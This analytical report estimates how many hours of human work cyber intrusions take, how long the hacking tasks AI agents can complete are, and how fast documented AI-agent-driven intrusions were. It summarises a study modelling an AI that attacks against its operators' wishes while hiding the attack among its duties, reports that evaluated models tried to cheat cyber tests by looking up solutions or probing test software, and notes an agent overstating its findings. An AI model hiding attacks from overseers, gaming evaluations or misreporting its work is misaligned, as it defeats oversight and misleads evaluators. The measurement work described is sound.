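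No patching schedule protects against a zero-day before its fix exists. Installing the fix quickly still matters, because other groups often start exploiting the same flaw, as three did with SharePoint. According to Duo, software makers patched 101 of the 153 zero-days in Mandiant's 2021–2022 sample within a week of the first known attack. Much of the remaining delay therefore comes from the organisations that have to install the patches.

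## How many hours of human work does an intrusion take?

Nobody outside the attacking group knows how many hours of human work most intrusions take. According to a leaked staff report, an Iranian operator attacked two websites and took part in a campaign against more than 580 modems within 44 working hours. A published estimate puts SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign of 2019–2020, at 64,000 hours, but most of its inputs are guesses.

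Attack workload is the right figure to compare with a task horizon because both are measured in hours of skilled human work. It also limits how long the longest unsplittable task can be. An intrusion that takes 30 hours of work in total can't contain a 40-hour task, however many weeks the intruder stays.

Investigators rarely have enough evidence to work out how many hours an intrusion took. A victim's logs show when an intruder did something, but not how long they prepared for it or how many colleagues helped. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that only the attacker knew everything that had happened in the SolarWinds hack.

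Even with complete timesheets, it would be unclear how to count the hours spent building tools, because groups reuse them. If a group spends 1,000 hours building a tool and uses it on 100 victims, the tool adds 10 hours to the average intrusion. But the group has to work all 1,000 hours before it can attack the first victim.

### What security testers charge for

Companies hire red teams to attack them as a real intruder would. Red teams bill for their time, so they know how much work each job takes, but they have little reason to publish it. Cyberis (2024), a British testing firm, lists rates of £1,100 to £1,500 per consultant day. At those rates, a £50,000 job would buy 33 to 45 days, or roughly 270 to 360 hours.

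An undated reference page, *Profile for Tiger teams*, describes a typical team as three to five people, sometimes up to ten, working for ten days to a month or longer. Three people working eight-hour days for ten days put in 240 hours, and ten people working full-time for four weeks put in 1,600.

The European Union requires much longer tests of important financial firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) calls for at least 12 weeks of active attack, after intelligence-gathering that typically lasts about four weeks. MFSA's *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), a guide from Malta's financial regulator, lists the minimum staffing as a manager and at least two testers for the external red team, plus at least two people for a separate intelligence team. If everyone worked 40-hour weeks, the attack would take 1,440 hours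 and the intelligence work 320, or 1,760 in total. But the rules set calendar weeks rather than hours, so the testers may work part-time or bring more people.

Red teams also get help that a real attacker wouldn't. When testers get stuck, the company may give them information or access, which the regulation calls a "leg-up". mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* describes a team that asked for the addresses and names of certain systems. The testers later concluded that they could have gathered most of this themselves, but that it would have taken too long. Test hours therefore understate what an unaided attacker would need against the same bank. They probably overstate what most criminals spend, since a criminal who finds a bank too difficult can attack someone else.

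### An attacker's own timesheets

In October 2025, internal documents from an Iranian state-linked espionage group appeared online. The security company CloudSEK considers the leak credible. According to DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025), operators filed monthly reviews listing their hours and completed tasks, and an entry log recorded their attendance at a shared workplace.

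CloudSEK found monthly totals of 44 to more than 202 hours per person. Some come from attendance sheets and others from reports of project work, and the two can differ. One employee was present for 180 hours in a month but spent 150 of them on operations.

Of the sources here, the 44-hour report comes closest to a measured workload. It covers one operator's work in early 2024, including the attacks on the two websites and the modem campaign, so the attack on either website can't have taken more than 44 hours of that operator's time. Colleagues may have added hours, and a technical manager helped with the modems.

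The group's total labour is harder to use. Ynet's *Iran’s 'Department 40'* reports that 60 people worked under the unit's leader. If each worked 150 hours a month, they would supply 9,000 hours a month, but they ran campaigns in several countries at once. If those hours produced 60 intrusions, the average would be 150 hours per intrusion, and if they produced six, it would be 1,500. Headcounts from indictments or leaked chats have the same limitation, because they give the size of a workforce but not how much of its time went to any one intrusion.

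### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes software that companies use to manage their networks. Attackers broke into its systems and added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to updates for its Orion product. Customers who installed the updates also installed the backdoor.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 September 2019 | Attackers gain access to SolarWinds |
| 12 September 2019 | First known test of inserting code |
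| October 2019 | An Orion release carries harmless test code |
| December 2019 – March 2020 | Attackers acquire most of their servers and web addresses |
| 20 February 2020 | Attackers deploy the backdoor |
| March – June 2020 | Updates carry it to as many as 18,000 customers |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from SolarWinds's systems |
| December 2020 | The security company FireEye finds the backdoor |

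The exact dates come from Cybersecurity Dive. The details of the test release and the removal come from SolarWinds, and the infrastructure dates come from Unit 42. The rest comes from the Senate hearing.

The timeline gives little indication of how many people did the work. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had analysed the engineering steps it had seen and concluded that "at least 1,000" skilled engineers had taken part. He didn't say how long they had worked. Microsoft was also one of the companies breached, and a breach is less embarrassing when the attackers are numerous.

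Security researcher Robert Graham argued on his blog Errata Security (2021) that the true number was probably below 100. He wrote that copying software to a specification takes about ten times the effort of creating it, because the original programmers can build whatever suits them. His own internet scanning program took six months to write, yet tools that price software by the amount of code would value it at several million dollars. He also pointed out that hackers exploit lucky breaks, and that breaking into any account at all may take seconds even when a particular account is very hard to break into.

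Graham's factor of ten is a rule of thumb, and he applied it to what he took to be Microsoft's estimate of the effort needed to reproduce the attack. In the hearing, Smith described an estimate of how many engineers had worked on the attack. If Microsoft's staff estimated that number, there is no reason to divide it by ten. Graham's broader point that attackers need less formal engineering than Microsoft does is still a reason to doubt a figure as high as 1,000.

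### The ERA study

*Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, a study from the 2023 ERA research fellowship, turns such headcounts into hours. Its title uses the industry's term for state-linked groups that mount large, long-running attacks. The author cut Smith's 1,000 engineers to about 200 to allow for exaggeration, then assumed that each worked 40 hours a week for the equivalent of eight weeks during the 14-month campaign:

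200 people × 40 hours × 8 weeks = 64,000 hours

The author wanted only an order of magnitude and gave no evidence for either the 200 people or the eight weeks. The total would be 320,000 hours with Smith's 1,000 people and 32,000 with 100. The blogger Gruber (2021), who admits to knowing none of the details, worries more about a team small enough to fit in a car. Five people working full-time for all 14 months would put in about 12,000 hours.

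These totals also cover far more than one intrusion. The US government knew of about 100 organisations that the attackers went on to exploit, so 64,000 hours averages 640 per organisation. Some of the work increased with the number of victims. CrowdStrike's Kurtz testified that the attackers used separate internet addresses to control their access to each one.

The ERA study puts the lower bound for an attack on a high-value target, such as a government department, at 10,000 hours. Besides SolarWinds, the author considered APT1, a Chinese group that used about 1,000 servers, and judged by intuition that assembling such a network would take at least 10,000 hours. In a later exchange with a reader, the author accepted that an exceptional team might need only thousands of hours, or even hundreds, though hundreds seemed unlikely, and that a weak team might need hundreds of thousands. The 10,000-hour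 figure is therefore better read as a guess at the typical effort than as a lower bound.

### From workload to calendar time

The study then estimates how long AI agents would take to do the same work:

T = W / (N × V × F)

T is the calendar time in hours and W is the attack workload. N is the number of agents, V is their speed relative to a human, and F is the share of their actions spent on the attack. The formula includes F because the study is about an AI system that attacks someone against its operators' wishes and hides the attack among its ordinary duties.

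In one example, 100 agents (N) work at five times human speed (V) and spend 1% of their actions (F) on the attack. Together they do N × V × F = 100 × 5 × 0.01 = 5 hours of human work on the attack per hour. An attack that requires 10,000 hours of human work would take them 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks.

The first row of the study's table contains an error. It lists 100 hours for ten agents working at ten times human speed, again with F = 0.01. N × V × F is then 1, so the formula gives 10,000 hours, or almost 14 months. The 100-hour figure would be right if the agents spent all their time on the attack.

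Agents run by criminals or spies have nothing to hide from their operators, so F is 1. In the 12-week example, that would cut the time from 2,000 hours to 20. The study's long attack times therefore don't apply to people who use AI to attack others.

Twenty hours is implausibly short, because the formula assumes that 100 agents can divide the work perfectly. Gruber makes the same objection to Smith's 1,000 engineers, citing the software engineer Fred Brooks's maxim that adding people to a late project makes it later. Some steps also need the results of earlier ones, and others have to wait for the victim to act. After putting test code into Orion, the SolarWinds attackers had to wait for the company to build its next release to see whether the code had survived.

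A more realistic version separates the work that agents can share from the work that has to happen in sequence:

T = D + S / (V × F) + (W − S) / (N × V × F)

S is the hours of work that must be done in sequence, and D is the time spent waiting for outside events. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 hours are sequential, the waiting adds up to 30 days, and F is 1. The sequential work then takes 100 hours, the work shared among the agents takes 19, and the waiting takes 720, for a total of 839 hours, or about five weeks. Doubling the number of agents to 200 would save less than ten hours.

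Both versions also assume that the agents can do every step of the attack. If none of them can do one of the steps, adding more agents or running them faster won't complete the attack.

The inputs to the original formula are so uncertain that its answer is unreliable. If any one of them is wrong by a factor of three, the 2,000 hours become 667 or 6,000, which is four weeks or eight months. If all four are wrong by that much in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 81, which makes it 25 hours or 18 years. Independent errors would partly cancel, and the combined error would typically be a factor of nine, giving a range of nine days to two years. Even this range may be too narrow, because W is the product of two guesses, the number of people and the weeks they worked. If both were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the SolarWinds estimate would be about 7,000 or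 576,000 hours.

### Workload by type of intrusion

These figures are rough ranges for four types of intrusion. "Measured" means someone recorded the hours, "estimated" means the hours are calculated from recorded durations or reported team sizes, and "guessed" means at least one essential input has no supporting evidence.

| Type of intrusion | Low figure | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic attack on one exposed target | A few minutes (guessed) | 44 hours (measured) |
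| Extortion of one company | 17 hours (estimated) | 240 hours (estimated) |
| Espionage in one organisation | 320 hours (guessed) | 1,900 hours (estimated) |
| Supply-chain or industrial attack | 12,000 hours (guessed) | 320,000 hours (guessed) |

The 44 hours are the Iranian operator's monthly total, so the work on a single target was probably much shorter.

For extortion, the low figure assumes that one person worked throughout the ransomware attack that Sophos tracked, and it excludes preparation. The high figure comes from the three-person, ten-day red-team job, which is only a stand-in because testers don't have to negotiate a ransom.

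The low figure for espionage is the work of 100 people on the SolarWinds attack divided by about 100 organisations. The high figure is the 1,760 hours for an EU test plus an hour a day of reading the victim's mail for 122 days, the median length of an espionage intrusion in Mandiant's cases.

The last row uses Gruber's imagined carload of hackers and Smith's 1,000 engineers. Industrial attacks fit within the same range, judging by Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. The ERA study cites an estimate that ten skilled engineers needed two to three years to write it. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is an estimated 40,000 to 60,000 hours for the code alone.

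Much of the jump between the last two rows arises because the supply-chain figures cover a whole campaign, including preparation and about 100 victims, while the espionage figures cover one organisation.

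## How long are the hacking tasks that AI agents can complete?

In spring 2026, the best AI models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert about two hours, when testers tightly limited how much text the models could read and write. With a limit 20 times as high, that length rose to about 14 hours. Both estimates come from *More compute, more capability* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, often before their release. Stronger models have come out since, but AISI's tasks are too short to show how much longer a task they can complete.

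### AISI's series

AISI estimates horizons from its "narrow cyber suite". In each task the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, and it succeeds if it retrieves a hidden string of characters, the "flag". The easiest tasks suit someone like a data analyst with no security background, and the hardest usually call for more than ten years' experience. AISI relates the chance of success to the time a human expert would need, as METR does for software. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

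AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has 2.5 million tokens for each. (A token is a word or part of a word, and the limit covers everything the model reads and writes in one attempt.) If the 50% horizon is four to six times the 80% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found for software, Sonnet 4.5 would have an even chance at tasks of about 64 to 96 minutes. At least one other model at the time was better at hacking, so the longest 80% horizon was above 16 minutes.

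AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9.

The curve is based on only a few models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the trend. That check can't reveal an error that affects every model, such as wrong estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If all the estimates were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would still be right. If only the long tasks were overestimated, progress would look faster than it was. AISI calculates a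 similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks, which is somewhat reassuring.

### Why the measure ran out

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than the trend predicted, but AISI couldn't say how much better because they solved even the longest tasks in the suite. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

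Estimating a horizon requires failures. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, its success rate must drop somewhere beyond them, but the data don't show where. Horizons of 20 and 200 hours would both fit the results. AISI's upper error bars for the two models are therefore very large, and without the token limit it couldn't calculate horizons for them at all. The later 14-hour estimate has the same weakness, since it lies beyond the 12-hour task.

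Even the perfect score on long tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because repeated attempts at the same six tasks show little about how a model would do on others. A model that could do only 61% of all hacking tasks of that length would still complete six randomly chosen tasks about one time in twenty. AISI also has few measurements of how long these six tasks take people.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) instead combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of building exploits, into a single index that doesn't require human completion times. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This supports AISI's finding of a jump but, like AISI's work, leaves open whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

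### More tokens, longer tasks

AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones, but a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Based on the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each task, AISI found that a task that takes a human one minute needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions, and a week's work needs billions. Token use varies widely around this rule. For example, Mythos Preview finished eight-hour tasks with 2.5 million tokens.

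Attackers don't have to accept such a limit, and lifting it is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

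*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds across models and subjects. On 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Extra tokens helped much less on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, where raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million added just 0.3 percentage points. In the cyber tests, the agents learned whether each answer was correct and could try again. That is fairly realistic for building an exploit on a private copy, but not for finding a company's most valuable files, where an intruder gets no such confirmation.

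The budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI found that raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, and the frontier's from 2 hours to 14. Because newer models gain more from extra tokens, the trend over the past year's models is about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Applied to AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, that would mean doubling every 2.9 months, but this is only a rough conversion because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period.

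### Whose hours count

Earlier estimates put the horizon much lower. In mid-2025 Peters, a software engineer who funded the work himself, estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons were doubling every five months. He used 552 tasks, ranging from commands that take half a second to a competition problem that took the first team to solve it 25 hours. Each model had one attempt per task and, on the hacking problems, could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times.

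His human times help explain why the figure was so low. For the hardest set of tasks, he used the time of the first team in a competition to find the answer, and such teams are among the fastest in the world. For most of the others, he had to estimate the times with AI assistance. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) instead used median times from a public competition in March 2025 with 8,129 registered human teams. The AI agents could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. The tasks and agents also differed, so the choice of humans doesn't explain all of the tenfold gap, but a task that takes an elite team six minutes could easily take an average competitor much longer.

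In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged the single attempts and the AI-assisted times as limitations, and noted that all his longer tasks came from competitions, which cover only a narrow part of real hacking. The follow-up study came from Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit that grew out of his work. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026), it involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The study found that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of about three hours.

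Most of the difference between Peters's six minutes and Lyptus's three hours presumably comes from the change of method, so the two figures should not be treated as points on one trend. The best models in the two studies are about ten months apart, and a 31-fold increase in that time would mean the horizon doubled every two months. At Lyptus's own doubling time of 5.7 months, it would have grown a little more than threefold.

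Lyptus also tested GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens instead of two million, and the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. According to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so it got a second attempt as well as more tokens. Retrying may account for some of the increase, because an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt would have a 75% chance of completing it in two, even with the same budget for each. AISI avoids this problem by checking how far the same attempts had got at each budget.

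| Study | Models | Success rate | Budget per attempt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | Best of mid-2025 | 50% | Up to 25 tool uses | 6 minutes |
| Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million tokens | 3.1 hours |
| Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex, failures rerun | 50% | 10 million tokens | 10.5 hours |
| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | 16 minutes |
| AISI | Best of spring 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million tokens | About 2 hours |
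| AISI | Best of spring 2026 | 80% | 50 million tokens | About 14 hours |

### Two simulated networks

AISI built two cyber ranges to test whether an agent can keep a long attack going, which short tasks can't show. The ranges are simulated networks that an agent attacks in a series of steps that build on each other. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four zones, and has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a plant. In both, the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could break in from outside.

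*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI's paper on the ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The later results on the company network come from AISI's posts, except for the most recent, which onyxdigital quotes in *It was in the system card* from a document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Complete takeovers |
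|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 100 million | – | 8 of 10 |

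No model completed the network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Even a run of 100 million tokens cost only about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

Ten attempts are too few to rank the top models. A model with a true success rate of 50% would complete between three and seven of ten attempts 89% of the time, so even the two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts in its first test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI later reported three. The change from no takeovers to several in ten is much firmer evidence of a difference in ability than any gap among the models that succeed.

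Counting steps can make a partial attack look more complete than it is. The best run in AISI's paper reached step 22 of 32, but those 22 steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. The remaining ten steps would take a human longer, averaging 48 minutes each compared with 16 for the first 22.

Weaker models stop much earlier. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such results don't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a plan long enough.

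On the industrial network, the newest models in AISI's paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't complete the attack either. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

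AISI estimated in its paper that a human would take 14 hours to attack the company network, but gave a figure of 20 hours in its April post and later ones. It didn't explain the revision in the April post. With the higher figure, the same success counts as completing a task 43% longer. That difference is about half a doubling, or more than two months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

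Neither figure is a task horizon, and AISI doesn't use the ranges to estimate horizons because it has too few of them. The 20 hours also cover 32 steps that average 38 minutes each. An agent that completes the network has shown that it can remember and use what it found over many steps, but it may never have faced a single problem that would take an expert a day. The range is therefore better evidence about an attack's total workload than about the longest task in it that can't be split.

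The ranges also had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with monitoring and live incident response. In July its ranges still had neither, and AISI listed no results from a defended range among its posts up to late October.

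### Shortcuts and their effect on scores

A test score is too high if the agent got the flag by breaking the task's rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's cyber tests. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others probed the test software for the answer or attacked a machine that wasn't the target. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of the five models analysed.

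These attempts may not have affected AISI's results. Its staff read the records of the runs before publishing a capability score, and to the best of their knowledge they have caught every shortcut. The same may not be true of every evaluator. Peters caught models looking up published solutions several times before he restricted their internet access, and AISI says the problem significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

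There are so few long tasks that a horizon is especially sensitive to scoring mistakes on them. In AISI's suite, one false success among the six longest tasks would raise the success rate for that group by 17 percentage points. An agent can get a false success by finding a published solution, but this shortcut often wouldn't help a real attacker, because nobody has published the solution to a particular company's network.

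### Results since May 2026

Models have kept improving on AISI's company network. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result there, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI judged Mythos 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 5 to be about equally capable. Anthropic likewise found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, and later described Mythos 5.1 as equal to Mythos 5 or better. By the time AISI tested Opus 5, it had three ranges. Opus 5 completed the first, the company network, in eight of ten attempts, so that range is also close to being too easy to measure further improvement.

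AI agents have more room for improvement on Irregular's tests. *CyScenarioBench* introduces multi-stage attacks that the company built because existing benchmarks mostly consisted of short tasks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex completed none of the scenarios, and its *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the successor model, GPT-5.4, completed some. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

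Irregular also tested both models on 226 challenges involving real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular doesn't report how long the challenges take people, so these results can't be converted into a time horizon.

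Neither AISI nor Lyptus appears to have published a cyber horizon for the current leading models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Gemini 4. Estimates based on the old trends vary too widely to be much use. From 14 hours in April 2026, the horizon would have reached 28 hours by December if it doubled every 8 months, 46 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months, and 95 hours if it doubled every 2.9 months.

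## How fast were real intrusions in which AI agents did the work?

Published durations for intrusions in which AI agents did most of the work range from less than 10 hours to 12 days. In the fastest one, a human made the important decisions. The one with the least human involvement took four and a half days.

Two of the best-known cases are an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and an extortion attack that the cloud security company Sysdig disclosed in July 2026. Neither has a published total time, but both disclosures give times for individual steps.

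### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) names the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

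The attackers chose the targets and built software that split each intrusion into small jobs for several copies of Claude. Claude explored the targets' systems, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords, moved through the networks and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The attackers approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of which data to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

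| Phase | Claude's time | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring a target, exploiting a flaw and looking around inside | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database, copying it and sorting the contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the short times in each row belong together, and the long times do too, a reviewer spent two to three and a half minutes per hour of Claude's work. At that rate, one person could in principle have supervised 18 to 30 copies of Claude at once. This helps explain how the group could pursue so many targets, but it doesn't show that any single intrusion was quick.

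Anthropic gives no start-to-finish time for any of the intrusions. The "ten days" in its report refers to the time Anthropic spent investigating and banning accounts, not the length of the campaign. Claude kept track of its work across sessions that spanned several days, so at least some of the intrusions presumably lasted that long, although the two timed phases add up to only 3 to 10 hours. Waiting for approval may account for part of the difference. If an agent finishes at midnight and its operator doesn't look at the result until nine in the morning, a ten-minute decision delays the intrusion by about nine hours.

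Claude also made mistakes that somebody had to catch. It often overstated its findings, and it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or "secrets" that were already public. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models may make fewer of them than the models of September 2025 did.

Anthropic could see everything the group asked Claude to do, so its account of Claude's work is strong, but it couldn't see what the attackers did with other tools. The 80–90% figure is an estimate from patterns of activity. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second".

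### JadePuffer

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent entered an internet-facing server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords, and then moved on to its real target, a company's database server. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note.

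In one sequence for which Clark gives exact times, the agent created an administrator account, failed to log in with it, worked out what had gone wrong, rebuilt the account and logged in within 54 seconds. Sysdig emphasises the 31 seconds between the failed login and the corrected code. Clark's claim that a human would need much longer is plausible, but nobody timed a human on the same steps.

The agent took a step every 13 or 14 seconds in that sequence. Sysdig counted more than 600 payloads (separate pieces of code that the agent sent to run on its victims' machines) across the whole operation. At the same pace, 600 payloads would take about two and a quarter hours, but this is a rough estimate because the sequence may have been faster than most. The operation probably took much longer in calendar time, since Sysdig saw the same operator's agent at work in sessions weeks apart.

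The agent had help before it started. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Clark as saying that a human chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also logged in to the database server with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal. Someone may have obtained that password in an earlier intrusion, and getting it could have been the hardest part of the attack.

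Expel, a security company that competes for similar customers, disputes how others have described the case. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Expel's Aaron Walton, who says that a human directed the agent and did so like an amateur. His evidence is that the operator didn't make sure the decryption key was saved and gave no bitcoin address for the ransom.

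Walton is right about the key. The agent displayed it once and never stored it, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying. The point about the address is weaker, because the ransom note did contain one. That address appears as an example throughout Bitcoin's documentation and also belongs to a real wallet. Sysdig can't tell whether the model copied it from its training data or the operator supplied it.

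Nobody disputes that a human started the attack, so the disagreement is mostly about how much credit the agent deserves. Expel's objection does show how the lack of supervision weakened the attack. A few minutes of checking, of the kind GTG-1002's operators did, could have revealed that the key was missing. The operator didn't check, and the victim had no good reason to pay.

Clark names no defence that stopped the agent. A changed default setting blocked one line of attack, and the agent used another. The database server was neglected and exposed to the internet, so the case shows little about well-run networks. Clark also mentions a "jail" holding the agent's files and text "planted" for it to read. This suggests the first server was a decoy, which would explain why Sysdig's record is so detailed. Sysdig reconstructed the attack on the second server from code it captured on the first.

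### Two attacks that lasted days

A week after Sysdig's disclosure, the security company Sygnia reported that AI had cut a weeks-long attack on a cloud target to 72 hours. The attacker worked alone, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target*. The "weeks" figure is an estimate, since nobody carried out the same attack without AI. If the attack would otherwise have taken two weeks, AI cut the calendar time to a little over a fifth.

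The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is documented much more precisely. The agent that carried it out ran on models OpenAI was testing at the time. Hugging Face's technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, just under 108 hours. The agent spent about two and a half days of that time inside the company's systems.

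Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night. According to Fortune (2026), most of them failed. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of how much work the attack required. An experienced person would probably have recognised many of the dead ends and never tried them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The disclosure is dated Thursday 16 July and places the detection earlier that week, by which time the agent had probably been active for almost four days. The timings come from the victim's investigation. If the investigators missed any actions, the true pace was faster, but the 108 hours would be shorter only if the start or end time is wrong.

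### Unit 42's ten hours

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), from Unit 42, describes the fastest case, in which an extortionist's agents used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques against a company in less than 10 hours. The agents mapped the internal systems and found passwords that developers had left in program code. The attacker used these passwords to reach the company's store of administrator credentials, and then its cloud accounts and AI services. None of this required a zero-day. The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page report on the victim's security.

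A human set the goals and made the decisions with serious consequences. Citing a diagram in Unit 42's post, *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of the case, adds that the human also judged which paths were working and restarted blocked tasks. The agents failed at one step, planting backdoors in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, because a rule blocked unreviewed changes to those files. Cornelißen points out that any development team could switch on such a rule in an afternoon.

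Unit 42 estimates that the same effort would normally take humans around two weeks, but it doesn't explain whose hours it counts. The 10 hours, by contrast, come from the investigation.

| Reading of "two weeks" | Human hours | Divided by 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One person, ten eight-hour days | 80 | 8 |
| Two weeks on the calendar | 336 | About 34 |
| Two teams of three, ten eight-hour days each | 480 | 48 |

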